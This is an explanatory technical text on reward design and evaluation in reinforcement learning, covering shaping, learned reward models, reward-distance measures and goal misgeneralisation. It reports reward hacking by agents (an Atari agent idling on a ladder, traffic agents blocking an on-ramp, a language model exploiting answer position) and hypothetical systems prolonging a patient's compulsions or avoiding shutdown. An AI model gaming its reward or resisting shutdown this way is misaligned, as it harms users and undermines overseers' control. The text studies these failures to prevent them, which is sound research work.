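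The bonus is useful because it changes when the agent gets feedback. Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent which starts training with the potential as its estimate of future reward makes the same updates as an agent that receives the bonus. The potential is therefore like a first guess that experience can correct. Klassen points out that the ideal guess is the true optimal value of each state, because the agent then has nothing left to learn about what comes later and can choose its actions by immediate reward alone.

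### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses preserve the optimal policies of the designer's original reward, even if that reward is a bad one. If the robot already gets 1 for each arrival on the shelf, adding any potential-based bonus will still leave cycling as its best policy. The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and a real training run may stop well short of one. A misleading potential can make that more likely.

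If an episode stops at step $T$, the bonuses add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$, so the total depends on the potential of the final state. If episodes can end in several states, the designer has to set the potential to zero in all of them, or the agent will gain by ending in the one with the highest potential.

The theorem's converse is weaker than summaries sometimes suggest. Abel and Herrmann state that a shaping bonus preserves the optimal policy "if and only if" it has this form. The abstract of *Policy invariance under reward transformations* states only that other changes may lead to suboptimal policies unless the designer knows more about the environment. In a particular environment, many other bonuses may be harmless. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the result by working out the full set of changes to a reward that preserve optimal policies.

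Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding DINO*, trained a small network to score progress on 24 simulated manipulation tasks from two camera images and a written goal. They then trained policies from scratch on eight of those tasks, using the simulator's record of success as the reward and adding a bonus with the network's score as the potential. Most of the solved tasks needed either this bonus or the simulator's own hand-written progress reward. A few, such as closing a window, needed only the record of success, and none of these rewards was enough for the assembly task.

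Krack and colleagues warn that the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply to their method, because an image shows only part of the state. They suggest giving the model a memory or showing it the whole episode, either of which can restore the guarantee. In their simulations, the two cameras usually showed the entire scene.

The warning may be a little too strict. The cancellation only requires the number added on arrival to equal the number subtracted on departure, and a fixed network gives the same number for the same image. A gripper that hovers in front of the shelf would get the potential of a shelved cup, but it couldn't gain reward by staying there. The only harm would be that the bonus wouldn't help it with the last few centimetres. The other part of the reward is likely to cause a more serious problem. A real robot has no simulator to record success, so a classifier has to do it, and shaping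 that satisfies the theorem would preserve the classifier's mistakes.

### When a means is rewarded as an end

Designers who use preference models may introduce progress rewards without intending to. When people judge a short clip, they tend to consider what it will lead to. Marklund and colleagues use a model of such judgements in which the appeal of a clip that ends in state $s_T$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V_*(s_T)$$

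The first term is the true reward during the clip. The second is the value of the final state under the best policy, measured relative to the long-run average reward. The usual training method assumes that only the first term affects the judges' choices, so it fits those choices with rewards alone.

A judge compares two one-step clips that start from the same state. In one the gripper moves towards the cup, and in the other it moves away. Neither clip shows a finished task, so the true rewards are equal, but the judge picks the first clip because it is more promising. The reward model can fit this choice only by giving a higher reward to the state near the cup. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons of this kind, linking all the states, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. Longer clips produce a mixture of reward and value.

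The judges were right that the gripper near the cup is in a better position. The problem arises when an agent collects that score at every step.

Marklund and colleagues show how bad this can get with an example that has three states. In the *common state* the reward is 0, and an attempt to leave succeeds with only a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. Success takes the agent to the *instrumental goal*, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move on to the *terminal goal*, which gives a large reward $M$ and then sends it back to the common state. The human wants the highest average reward per step, and the best policy is always to move on.

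With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, a full round takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is right everywhere except at the instrumental goal, where it is 1 instead of −1. Under the learned reward, a full round earns about 0.21 per step, whereas staying at the instrumental goal earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Even a mixture of 93 per cent true reward and 7 per cent value is enough to keep it there. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however small the share of value, the agent still stays there if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

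They name two conditions that make an environment vulnerable:

- Some states give a high reward but the agent can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their true reward is well below average.

In 2018, Ibarz and others trained agents on Atari games with learned rewards. In one of these games, Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key, and the game ends once the level is complete. The learned reward was high when the agent went up the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

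Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical cases. In the first, an AI therapist learns its reward from professionals' choices between transcripts of sessions with patients who wash their hands compulsively. Holding off for one minute is a good sign early in treatment, so it gets a high score. But a cured patient stops coming, so the system could collect more reward by prompting one-minute pauses for ever. In the second, the designers want a system to shut down, and the reward model gives credit for steps towards shutdown, which gives the system a reason to stay on and keep taking steps. The theorem about small mixtures covers only the three-state example, not these cases. Marklund and colleagues add that their definition of a mixture is probably too strict to fit real reward models exactly.

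Using value as a reward is therefore dangerous, although Klassen described the same function as the ideal potential. An agent rewarded with $V_*(s)$ collects that reward again at every step it spends in a promising state, whereas with $V_*$ as a potential it is rewarded only for the change in value from one state to the next. Adding this change to the true reward gives, on average, the *advantage* of an action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for all others, so the agent can't build up a surplus by waiting. In principle, designers could try to learn the advantage and use it as the reward. Marklund and colleagues cite 2024 work by Knox and others, which found that this preserves the optimal policies, but that agents did badly in a set of episodic tasks when the learned reward only approximated the advantage.

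### How experts choose the numbers

People who write rewards by hand make much the same mistake. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, an hour to design a reward for a simple grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry unless it ate at the previous step. It has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty at each step, and it can't eat while thirsty. The aim is for the agent to be free of hunger for as many of 200 steps as possible.

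The participants only had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. The simulator supplied these conditions without error, so no model had to recognise them from an image. Yet 53 per cent of the participants submitted rewards whose optimal policy failed the task for at least some positions of the food and water. 83 per cent of the rewards worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47 per cent worked when they were in opposite corners.

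One participant gave the highest reward, 1.0, to being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest, −1.0, to being both. They thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, so they gave 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 to being thirsty but not hungry. This is quite a sensible ranking of how promising the situations are. But the best policy under these rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 per step. If the food is nine steps away and the agent gets thirsty only after ten steps of eating, a round trip to the food earns less. The agent gains about 2.7 on the way there and 10 while it eats, then loses 9 on the way back, when it is both hungry and thirsty. The total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

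Booth and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the participants set their reward values by weighing how good each state was, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a bad idea, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function this participant chose gave 0.5 for exactly that state, and it failed when the food and water were far apart.

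Nearly all participants (97 per cent) added a reward for partial progress, although every available algorithm could learn the task from a reward of 1 for each step without hunger. The study covers a single toy task, so the percentages may not apply to other problems. But the task's difficulty is unlikely to explain the results, and professionals who design rewards for cars or factories must choose many more than four numbers.

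Booth and colleagues also tested 5,196 choices of the four numbers under other training settings. The ranking of the rewards at a discount factor of 0.99 was almost unrelated to their ranking at 0.8. One reward that did very poorly at 0.99 did several times better at 0.8. A reward that worked in someone else's project may therefore fail after a change that seems purely technical.

### Tasks that no score for single states can express

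Better numbers would have solved all the problems so far, but for some tasks no suitable numbers exist. Imagine a robot that puts a cup on one table and then another cup on a second table. Each cup can be red or blue, and the owner only wants the two to match. The reward depends on the table and the colour of the cup that the robot is placing at that moment. Let the rewards be $r_1$ and $b_1$ for red and blue at the first table, and $r_2$ and $b_2$ at the second. Then

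$$\underbrace{(r_1 + \gamma r_2) + (b_1 + \gamma b_2)}_{\text{two matching results}} = \underbrace{(r_1 + \gamma b_2) + (b_1 + \gamma r_2)}_{\text{two mismatched results}}$$

The two matching results have the same total reward as the two mismatched ones, so they can't both score higher than both mismatched results. For instance, if the owner raises the reward for red cups, red with red scores highest but blue with blue scores lowest.

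*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks no reward can express if it depends only on the current state, the state and action, or a single transition. Such tasks exist whether the designer specifies a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always goes in the same one. If the state consists only of the agent's position, no reward makes the four acceptable policies better than all the rest.

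The limit depends on what counts as the state. If the robot's state at the second table includes the colour of the first cup, a reward of 1 for a match easily expresses the task. Similarly, a reward model that scores a language model's finished answer can use everything in the answer. The limit applies when the reward model scores a single moment but the task depends on how several moments relate.

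Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in very small worlds, mostly with four states and three actions, and checked whether some reward could express each set. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share tended to be larger when the acceptable policies differed more from one another. We can't infer much about real tasks from these shares, because the sets were random and didn't represent what people want. A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), examines tasks that people do care about, such as balancing several objectives or avoiding risk, and derives conditions for when a reward of this type can express them.

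Abel and colleagues also give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. It calculates how often each acceptable policy visits each state, does the same for policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action, and looks for a reward under which the acceptable policies score higher. The designer needs a complete model of a finite environment and must know which environment the agent will be in, because a task may be expressible in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both.

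### Repairing a reward with preferences

After the boat race, OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the agent from going in circles. The agent on the ladder had learned from human feedback and got stuck anyway, so a lot depends on what people are asked to compare. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the designer's faulty reward and learn a correction to it:

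$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

The correction $g$ starts at zero. In each round, an agent trains on the current reward, and a judge compares the agent's episodes with those of a reference policy, which might come from a few human demonstrations. A neural network then learns a new $g$ from all the comparisons so far. Judging complete episodes instead of short clips requires less guessing about what a promising state will lead to.

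More than one correction can fit the judge's comparisons. Suppose the original reward gives 1 each time the cup arrives on the shelf, and the judge prefers an episode in which the robot shelves the cup once to one in which it repeatedly takes the cup down and shelves it again. The correction could raise the reward of the first episode or lower that of the second. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues penalise changes to rewards in the preferred episode, so their method tends to lower the reward of the other. They also penalise changes where the original reward already agreed with the judge. Both episodes include placing the cup on the shelf, but only the worse one includes taking it down. The natural correction is therefore to subtract reward for taking the cup down, which works if the amount subtracted exceeds 0.9.

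Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method in four simulated environments with known faults, including the traffic task that Laidlaw and colleagues used. In that task, an agent that maximises the cars' average speed uses its self-driving cars to block the on-ramp so that other cars cannot join the motorway. After two rounds of repair, their method did better than every alternative in three environments and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and using Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties. The final policy outperformed the reference policy in all four environments.

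The judge in these experiments was a program that compared episodes using the true reward, with some random errors. People might find it much harder to compare two complete episodes of a pandemic or a diabetic patient's treatment. The formal guarantees are also limited. One set applies to a version with extra exploration, which the experiments left out. The tested version is guaranteed to end up no worse than the reference policy only if the judge never errs and compares episodes by how far their actions fall short of the best ones. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues call this a strong assumption for their experiments.

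The correction also applies to single transitions, so it can't help with a task like the matching cups unless the state already records the first cup. A successful repair also doesn't always last when training continues. In traffic and pandemic control, agents that trained longer on the repaired reward did as well as before or better. In the diabetes task, where the original reward had put the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health, the agents' performance eventually declined again.

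## Does a reward model's test accuracy predict the behaviour it produces?

Suppose an engineer tests the shelf classifier on 10,000 images and it scores 9,990 of them perfectly. The other ten show the cup on top of a microwave, and the classifier scores them at 1 although the intended reward is 0, so its average error is 0.001. A robot that puts the cup on the microwave and leaves it there earns a predicted reward of 1 at every step but an intended reward of 0.

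The classifier scores the shelf and the microwave equally, so a robot that maximises its discounted return will use whichever it can reach sooner. If that is the microwave, the robot's *regret* (the intended return it loses by not following the best policy) equals all the intended return that the best policy would have achieved.

Ten false negatives would produce the same average error as ten false positives but usually do less harm. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that overly generous rewards account for most examples in a well-known list of reward hacking.

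### When a low average error is enough

Fluri and colleagues have made the point general: low training error does not guarantee low regret. The two averages use different weights. A test counts each state as often as it appears in the data, whereas a return counts it as often as the policy visits it. Let $D(s)$ be a state's share of the test data and $\mu_\pi(s)$ the share of its time that the policy spends there. If no state's share grows more than $K$-fold, then

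$$\sum_s \mu_\pi(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| \;\le\; K \sum_s D(s)\,|\hat r(s) - r(s)| = K\varepsilon$$

where $\hat r$ is the predicted reward, $r$ the intended reward and $\varepsilon$ the average test error. The trained policy can look better than it is by at most $K\varepsilon$ per step, and the best policy can look worse than it is by the same amount. If training finds the policy with the highest predicted reward, the regret is therefore at most $2K\varepsilon$ per step.

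With $K = 10$ and an error of 0.001, the bound is 0.02. In the microwave example, the robot's share of time in the misjudged state rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 100 per cent, so $K$ is about 1,000 and the bound is 2. A bound of 2 is useless because the robot can't lose more than 1 per step.

The bound is useful when the test data covers every state the agent could reach. In a grid with 50 equally common squares, $K$ can't exceed 50. It is also useful when the policy can't move far from the starting policy. Best-of-n sampling makes no answer more than $n$ times as likely as before, so choosing among 16 answers multiplies an error measured on the starting policy's own answers by at most 16. A KL penalty sets no such limit, which is why a policy could exploit one answer in 100,000 with only a small penalty. If the error is below $\delta$ in every state, the regret is below $2\delta$ per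 step whatever the policy does, but someone would have to check every state to know the largest error.

### When can one reward safely stand in for another?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask for a proxy that is safe however the policy changes. They call two rewards *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

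$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the expected returns under the two rewards. In other words, some change of policy would be an improvement under one reward and a setback under the other. A tie under one of them doesn't count.

In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the proxy and the owner's true reward form a hackable pair, because the proxy ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, while the owner values the two rooms more. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable, as long as the robot either always cleans a given room or never does.

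The second proxy fails once the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on the proxy, more than the 0.9 for a robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine days out of ten. The owner values the first robot at 1 and the second at 1.9.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. A pair of rewards is unhackable over all stochastic policies only if both rank the policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. As in the robot example, each reward is a direction in the space of visit frequencies. When two directions differ, some small step raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other, and a policy can take that step by shifting its action probabilities slightly. The result still holds if we consider only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies, because both sets leave room for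 small steps in every direction.

The result changes for a finite set of policies because there are gaps between its members. For any reward and any finite set in which at least two policies behave differently, Skalse and colleagues prove that some unhackable proxy exists that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the original. They turn the reward's direction gradually until two policies tie, and stop before their order reverses. The result covers the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, since that set is finite. But the existence of an unhackable proxy doesn't mean that a learned reward model will be one. Training also usually adjusts probabilities continuously, so the finite case better describes a team choosing among ten finished policies.

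Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict. It counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if they conflict only over behaviour that training would never discover, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. Nearly every learned reward is hackable by this definition, so it doesn't distinguish good reward models from bad ones. To do that, designers need to measure how far apart two rewards are.

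### Measuring the distance between rewards

Subtracting one reward from the other, state by state, doesn't work. Doubling every reward changes all the numbers and no behaviour, while rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 are numerically close and call for opposite behaviour. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, proposed a distance called EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison) that first removes differences which can't affect the best policy. To remove potential-based shaping, it replaces each reward with

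$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Capital letters stand for states and actions drawn at random. The terms in the expectation cancel any potential added to $R$. EPIC then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of transitions and converts it to a distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. The correlation does not depend on the rewards' scale. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

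Gleave and colleagues prove that if $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the best policies for rewards $R_A$ and $R_B$, the regret under $R_A$ of using $\pi_B$ is at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R_A\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\mathrm{EPIC}}(R_A, R_B)$$

$K$ again limits how much more often a transition occurs under the policies than in the chosen data. The bound holds even if the environment changes how it responds to the agent's actions, provided the data still covers the transitions the policies make. In the microwave example, if half of the images show a shelved cup, the EPIC distance is only about 0.03. With $K$ at 1,000 or more and $\gamma$ at 0.9, the bound exceeds 3,000. No policy can have a return above 10, so the theorem is correct but offers no protection here.

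Gleave and colleagues designed a similarly misleading reward, called Mirage, for a simulated maze in which an agent had to get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage was identical to the true reward except near a distant spot, where it was higher than at the goal. They measured each reward's distance from the true one using transitions from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture of the two, and then trained new policies on each reward.

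| Reward | Distance, random data | Distance, expert data | Distance, mixed data | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.2 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

On the expert's data, Mirage looked as good as the true reward. On random data, it still looked better than the preference model, even though the preference model trained a nearly perfect policy. Only the mixture of expert and random data revealed Mirage's flaw, because the expert's moves took the agent round the wall and the random moves took it away from the direct route. Apart from Mirage, which was designed to make the method fail, the reward models ranked in the same order on all three kinds of data.

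Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, object that EPIC's bound depends on the size of the rewards rather than on how much return is at stake. If the best and worst policies differ by only 1, a guarantee of losing no more than 5 is worthless. Their own family of distances (the name stands for standardised reward comparison) also ignores how a reward divides its payments among the possible outcomes of an action, as long as the average is the same. One version replaces the reward with

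$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big] - V^\pi(s)$$

for any fixed policy $\pi$, such as one that acts at random. This is the advantage of the action over that policy's usual behaviour. The method then rescales the results to a standard size and measures the distance $d$ between them.

Suppose $R_2$ rates policy $\pi_2$ at least as highly as $\pi_1$. Skalse and colleagues prove that the loss from preferring $\pi_2$, as judged by $R_1$, satisfies

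$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \le U \cdot \big(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\big) \cdot d(R_1, R_2)$$

where $U$ is a constant for the environment. This applies to any two policies, so it also covers training that stops before it reaches an optimum. They prove a lower bound of the same form too: if the distance is large, some pair of policies really does produce a large loss. The distance is 0 exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically. EPIC has no lower bound, and Gleave and colleagues point out that no distance could have one for every environment, since all policies are equally good in a world where actions make no difference. STARC gets its lower bound by taking a particular environment into account, so its guarantee has to be worked out again when the environment changes.

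In small random environments with 32 states, Skalse and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards. EPIC's correlation with actual regret was 0.778, and the comparable STARC distance reached 0.856. For a simulated arm with continuous movements, they had to estimate the distance from samples, and the estimate for two equivalent rewards was about 0.9 instead of 0, compared with 1.7 for opposite rewards. The estimates still put the rewards in the right order, so they could help to choose between reward models, but they are not guarantees. Calculating EPIC exactly requires every transition and, according to *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025), is feasible only in small environments.

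Both methods also need the true reward for comparison, which designers usually lack. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward models trained in different ways and trusting those that agree. This is sensible but, like an ensemble, it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

### What a benchmark score says about training

Developers of language models mostly judge reward models by their accuracy. The first widely used test, RewardBench, measures how often a reward model chooses the better of two answers. By 2024 it was becoming a poor guide to results after training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, among the top reward models, higher scores were associated with worse results.

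Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, replaced it with a harder test of 1,865 prompts. About 70 per cent are questions from real users that no earlier benchmark had published. In most cases the reward model has to pick one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25 per cent. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". A sixth group has several right answers. If the prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, the model should score every real colour above every wrong answer, without a strong preference for red over green. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. (The test is still in use, although *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out the sixth group because it doesn't fit a format with one best answer.)

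Malik and colleagues then tested whether a reward model's benchmark score predicts the quality of the answers it selects. They had one language model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven other tests, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The correlation between benchmark score and answer quality was 0.87.

Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy with PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm. Very low benchmark scores roughly predicted poor results. But reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 trained about equally good policies, as long as they came from the same line of base models as the policy. When they came from a different line, results dropped sharply, and some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy at all. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward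 model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

The limit on best-of-n sampling may explain part of the contrast, since picking from 16 answers can't make a rare mistake very common. The training experiment also provides little evidence about overoptimisation, because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each set of runs. A policy that improved and later collapsed would appear in the results at its peak.

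### Accurate models that teach slowly

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a reward model's accuracy from its *reward variance*. Accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly, and reward variance measures how much its scores differ among the answers that the current policy gives.

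Suppose a policy gives a good answer about half the time, a mediocre one about half the time, and gibberish almost never. One reward model scores these at 1, 0.99 and −1. It ranks every pair correctly, but the good and mediocre answers score only 0.01 apart, so the reward variance is tiny. A second model scores them at 1, −1 and 0. It gets one of the three pairs wrong, preferring gibberish to the mediocre answer, yet its first update pushes the policy towards the good answer 200 times as hard. With a KL penalty, the resulting policies stay different however long training runs. At the penalty strength of 0.1 used for the hovering gripper, the best policy gives the good answer only about 52 per cent of the time under the accurate model, and practically always under the inaccurate one.

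Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least in proportion to the variance of the reward model's scores raised to the power $-1/3$, so if the variance is a thousand times smaller, the minimum time is ten times longer. They also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and a very inaccurate one that makes it faster. The second proof assumes a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer, and shows only that such reward models exist. But experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory. In some cases, training on a proxy even produced a better policy than training on the true reward, because the proxy's scores varied more.

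Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model, so a reward model that works well for training one policy may be useless for another. This could partly explain the mismatches that Malik and colleagues found, though they didn't measure variance. High variance can also speed up learning of the wrong behaviour. If the robot leaves the cup on the microwave half the time and on the floor otherwise, the faulty classifier's rewards have the highest possible variance, and the robot will quickly learn to put the cup on the microwave.

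### Which features earn the reward?

Neither accuracy nor variance identifies what a reward model responds to. *SEAL* (2024) proposes to measure this as a *feature imprint*. The method labels each text with the features it contains. Target features are ones the designers want to reward, and spoiler features are ones the model has picked up by accident. A regression then estimates how many points each feature adds when the others stay the same:

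$$r(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, \mathbb{1}[x \text{ has feature } \tau] + \text{error}$$

Suppose accuracy adds 1.0 to the reward, a confident tone adds 0.6 and a neat list adds 0.5. An inaccurate answer with both the tone and the list then scores 1.1, while an accurate answer with neither scores 1.0. Because accuracy has the largest coefficient, the reward model may do well on a test in which tone and layout vary little, but a policy can still gain reward by learning to give inaccurate answers in a confident tone and a neat list. The regression can only find features that someone has labelled, and a simple sum misses features that matter only in combination.

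### Tests in order of cost

A designer could start with the cheap tests and go on to the next only if the reward model passes.

1. Measure accuracy on examples kept out of training, separately for each kind of failure. The wrong drawer is a reminder that easy failures can hide a serious one in the average. This test misses any failure that nobody collected.
2. Estimate the feature imprint, or compare answers that differ in one respect. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Wu surveys, tests whether a reward model notices small changes in content and resists differences in style. Features that nobody suspected will escape.
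3. Score fresh outputs from the policy that is about to train, and check both accuracy and variance on them. The result says little about outputs that the policy will produce only after it has changed.
4. If a trusted reward exists, as it may in a simulator, measure the EPIC or STARC distance on a mixture of competent and random behaviour. A mirage that neither kind of behaviour reaches will stay hidden.
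5. Let the reward model pick the best of more and more outputs, and have people or an independent sensor judge its picks. This exposes exploits that the starting policy sometimes produces by luck, but not those it would have to learn step by step.
6. Train a policy, and judge its behaviour without the reward model, throughout the run and not just at its best point.

The last test is the most direct, but a good result applies only to the policy and environment tested. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and a reward model that has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The agent correctly goes to A while A is reachable, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the worst state. In their maze, two reward models were each trained alongside a policy that performed well, with true returns of −5.4 and −5.1. When they trained new policies from scratch on the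 finished reward models, the returns were −27.3 and −30.7.

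## Does training on a reward make an agent want that reward?

A policy can fail in a new environment even if every reward it received in training was correct. In that case, the reward selected good behaviour, but the agent learned a different goal from the one its designers intended.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on a version in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 for touching the coin, which also ended the episode. When the researchers put the coin in random places after training, the agents still dodged the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and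 ran to the end of the level.

This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training. As with the red shelf, running right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward in every training level. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-hacking agent earns a high score, whereas the CoinRun agents scored badly on the reward they had been trained on.

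An agent that scores badly might simply be incompetent, so Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of its path $\tau$:

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R) \qquad\qquad p_{\text{device}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first explanation averages over goals $R$ that the agent might be pursuing, and the second over fixed rules $d$ that it might be following blindly, with each goal or rule weighted by its prior probability $\eta$. If the reward is low and the first explanation fits better, the agent has misgeneralised its goal. In a small grid world, the calculation gave a 99.99 per cent probability of being goal-directed to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 7 per cent to one that got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger worlds.

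The agents might have learned to run right or to run to the wall. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agents went through it and kept going in all 114 cases. Yet the agents' critic, which predicts returns, gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall. Whether the coin was visible made no discernible difference to the critic's values.

In another of their games, agents collected keys to open chests and were rewarded only for opening chests. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Marklund and colleagues' judges taught a reward model to treat a means as an end, whereas these agents learned to pursue keys even though the reward was only for chests.

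*How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. During training it could follow an expert that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that one too, and continued even though it could observe that its reward was negative.

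Language models can misgeneralise in similar ways. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer was always option A in training, and the model learned to choose that position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the more general point that training may cause goal misgeneralisation if it is ambiguous between two goals, even if every label is correct.

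### Which goal does an agent learn?

Placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, found that the proportion needed varies between tasks. They trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that usually lay in the top left corner of a maze. At test time, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese had been elsewhere in about 10 per cent of training levels. A version of the keys and chests task also needed about 10 per cent, and a third task needed about 1 per cent.

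If the cheese is away from the corner in one level in 1,000 and finding it is worth at most 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 per level on average. Real training is seldom accurate enough to eliminate such a small loss. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore let an adversary choose the training levels to maximise the mouse's regret. A mouse that ignores the cheese has high regret exactly when the cheese is away from the corner, so the adversary chooses more of those levels. The researchers prove that a policy with nearly the lowest possible worst-case regret can't misgeneralise in this way.

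Their strongest adversary could edit levels and knew the best possible return in each. Training with it was robust in all three tasks, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. But when the same kind of adversary had to estimate the best return from experience, training with it did worse than ordinary training on the keys-and-chests task. The method also assumes that designers can train the agent in the rare levels and that the reward is correct there, but a learned reward model may well be wrong in those levels.

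If training never separates two goals, which one the agent pursues depends on what is easy for the network to learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time, following colour rather than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so we can't safely predict from one experiment which feature an agent will follow in another.

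Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one kind of object, or first one kind and then another, and offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. Training had not determined how the agents should choose within these pairs, but their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and predicted the agent's choices with the formula that preference models use to predict human judges' choices. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90 per cent of held-back pairs.

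They also found that an agent could keep valuing a feature from its first task when the second task no longer rewarded it. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature less, so reversing the order of the tasks could change the agent's final preferences. Even in a toy maze, then, the final reward function alone is not enough to predict an agent's goals.

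### Reward as a cause of motives

The agents in CoinRun pursued a goal that was neither the intended one nor reward. In 2022 Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued that we shouldn't expect agents trained by policy-gradient methods to make reward their main goal. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and these don't have to be about reward.

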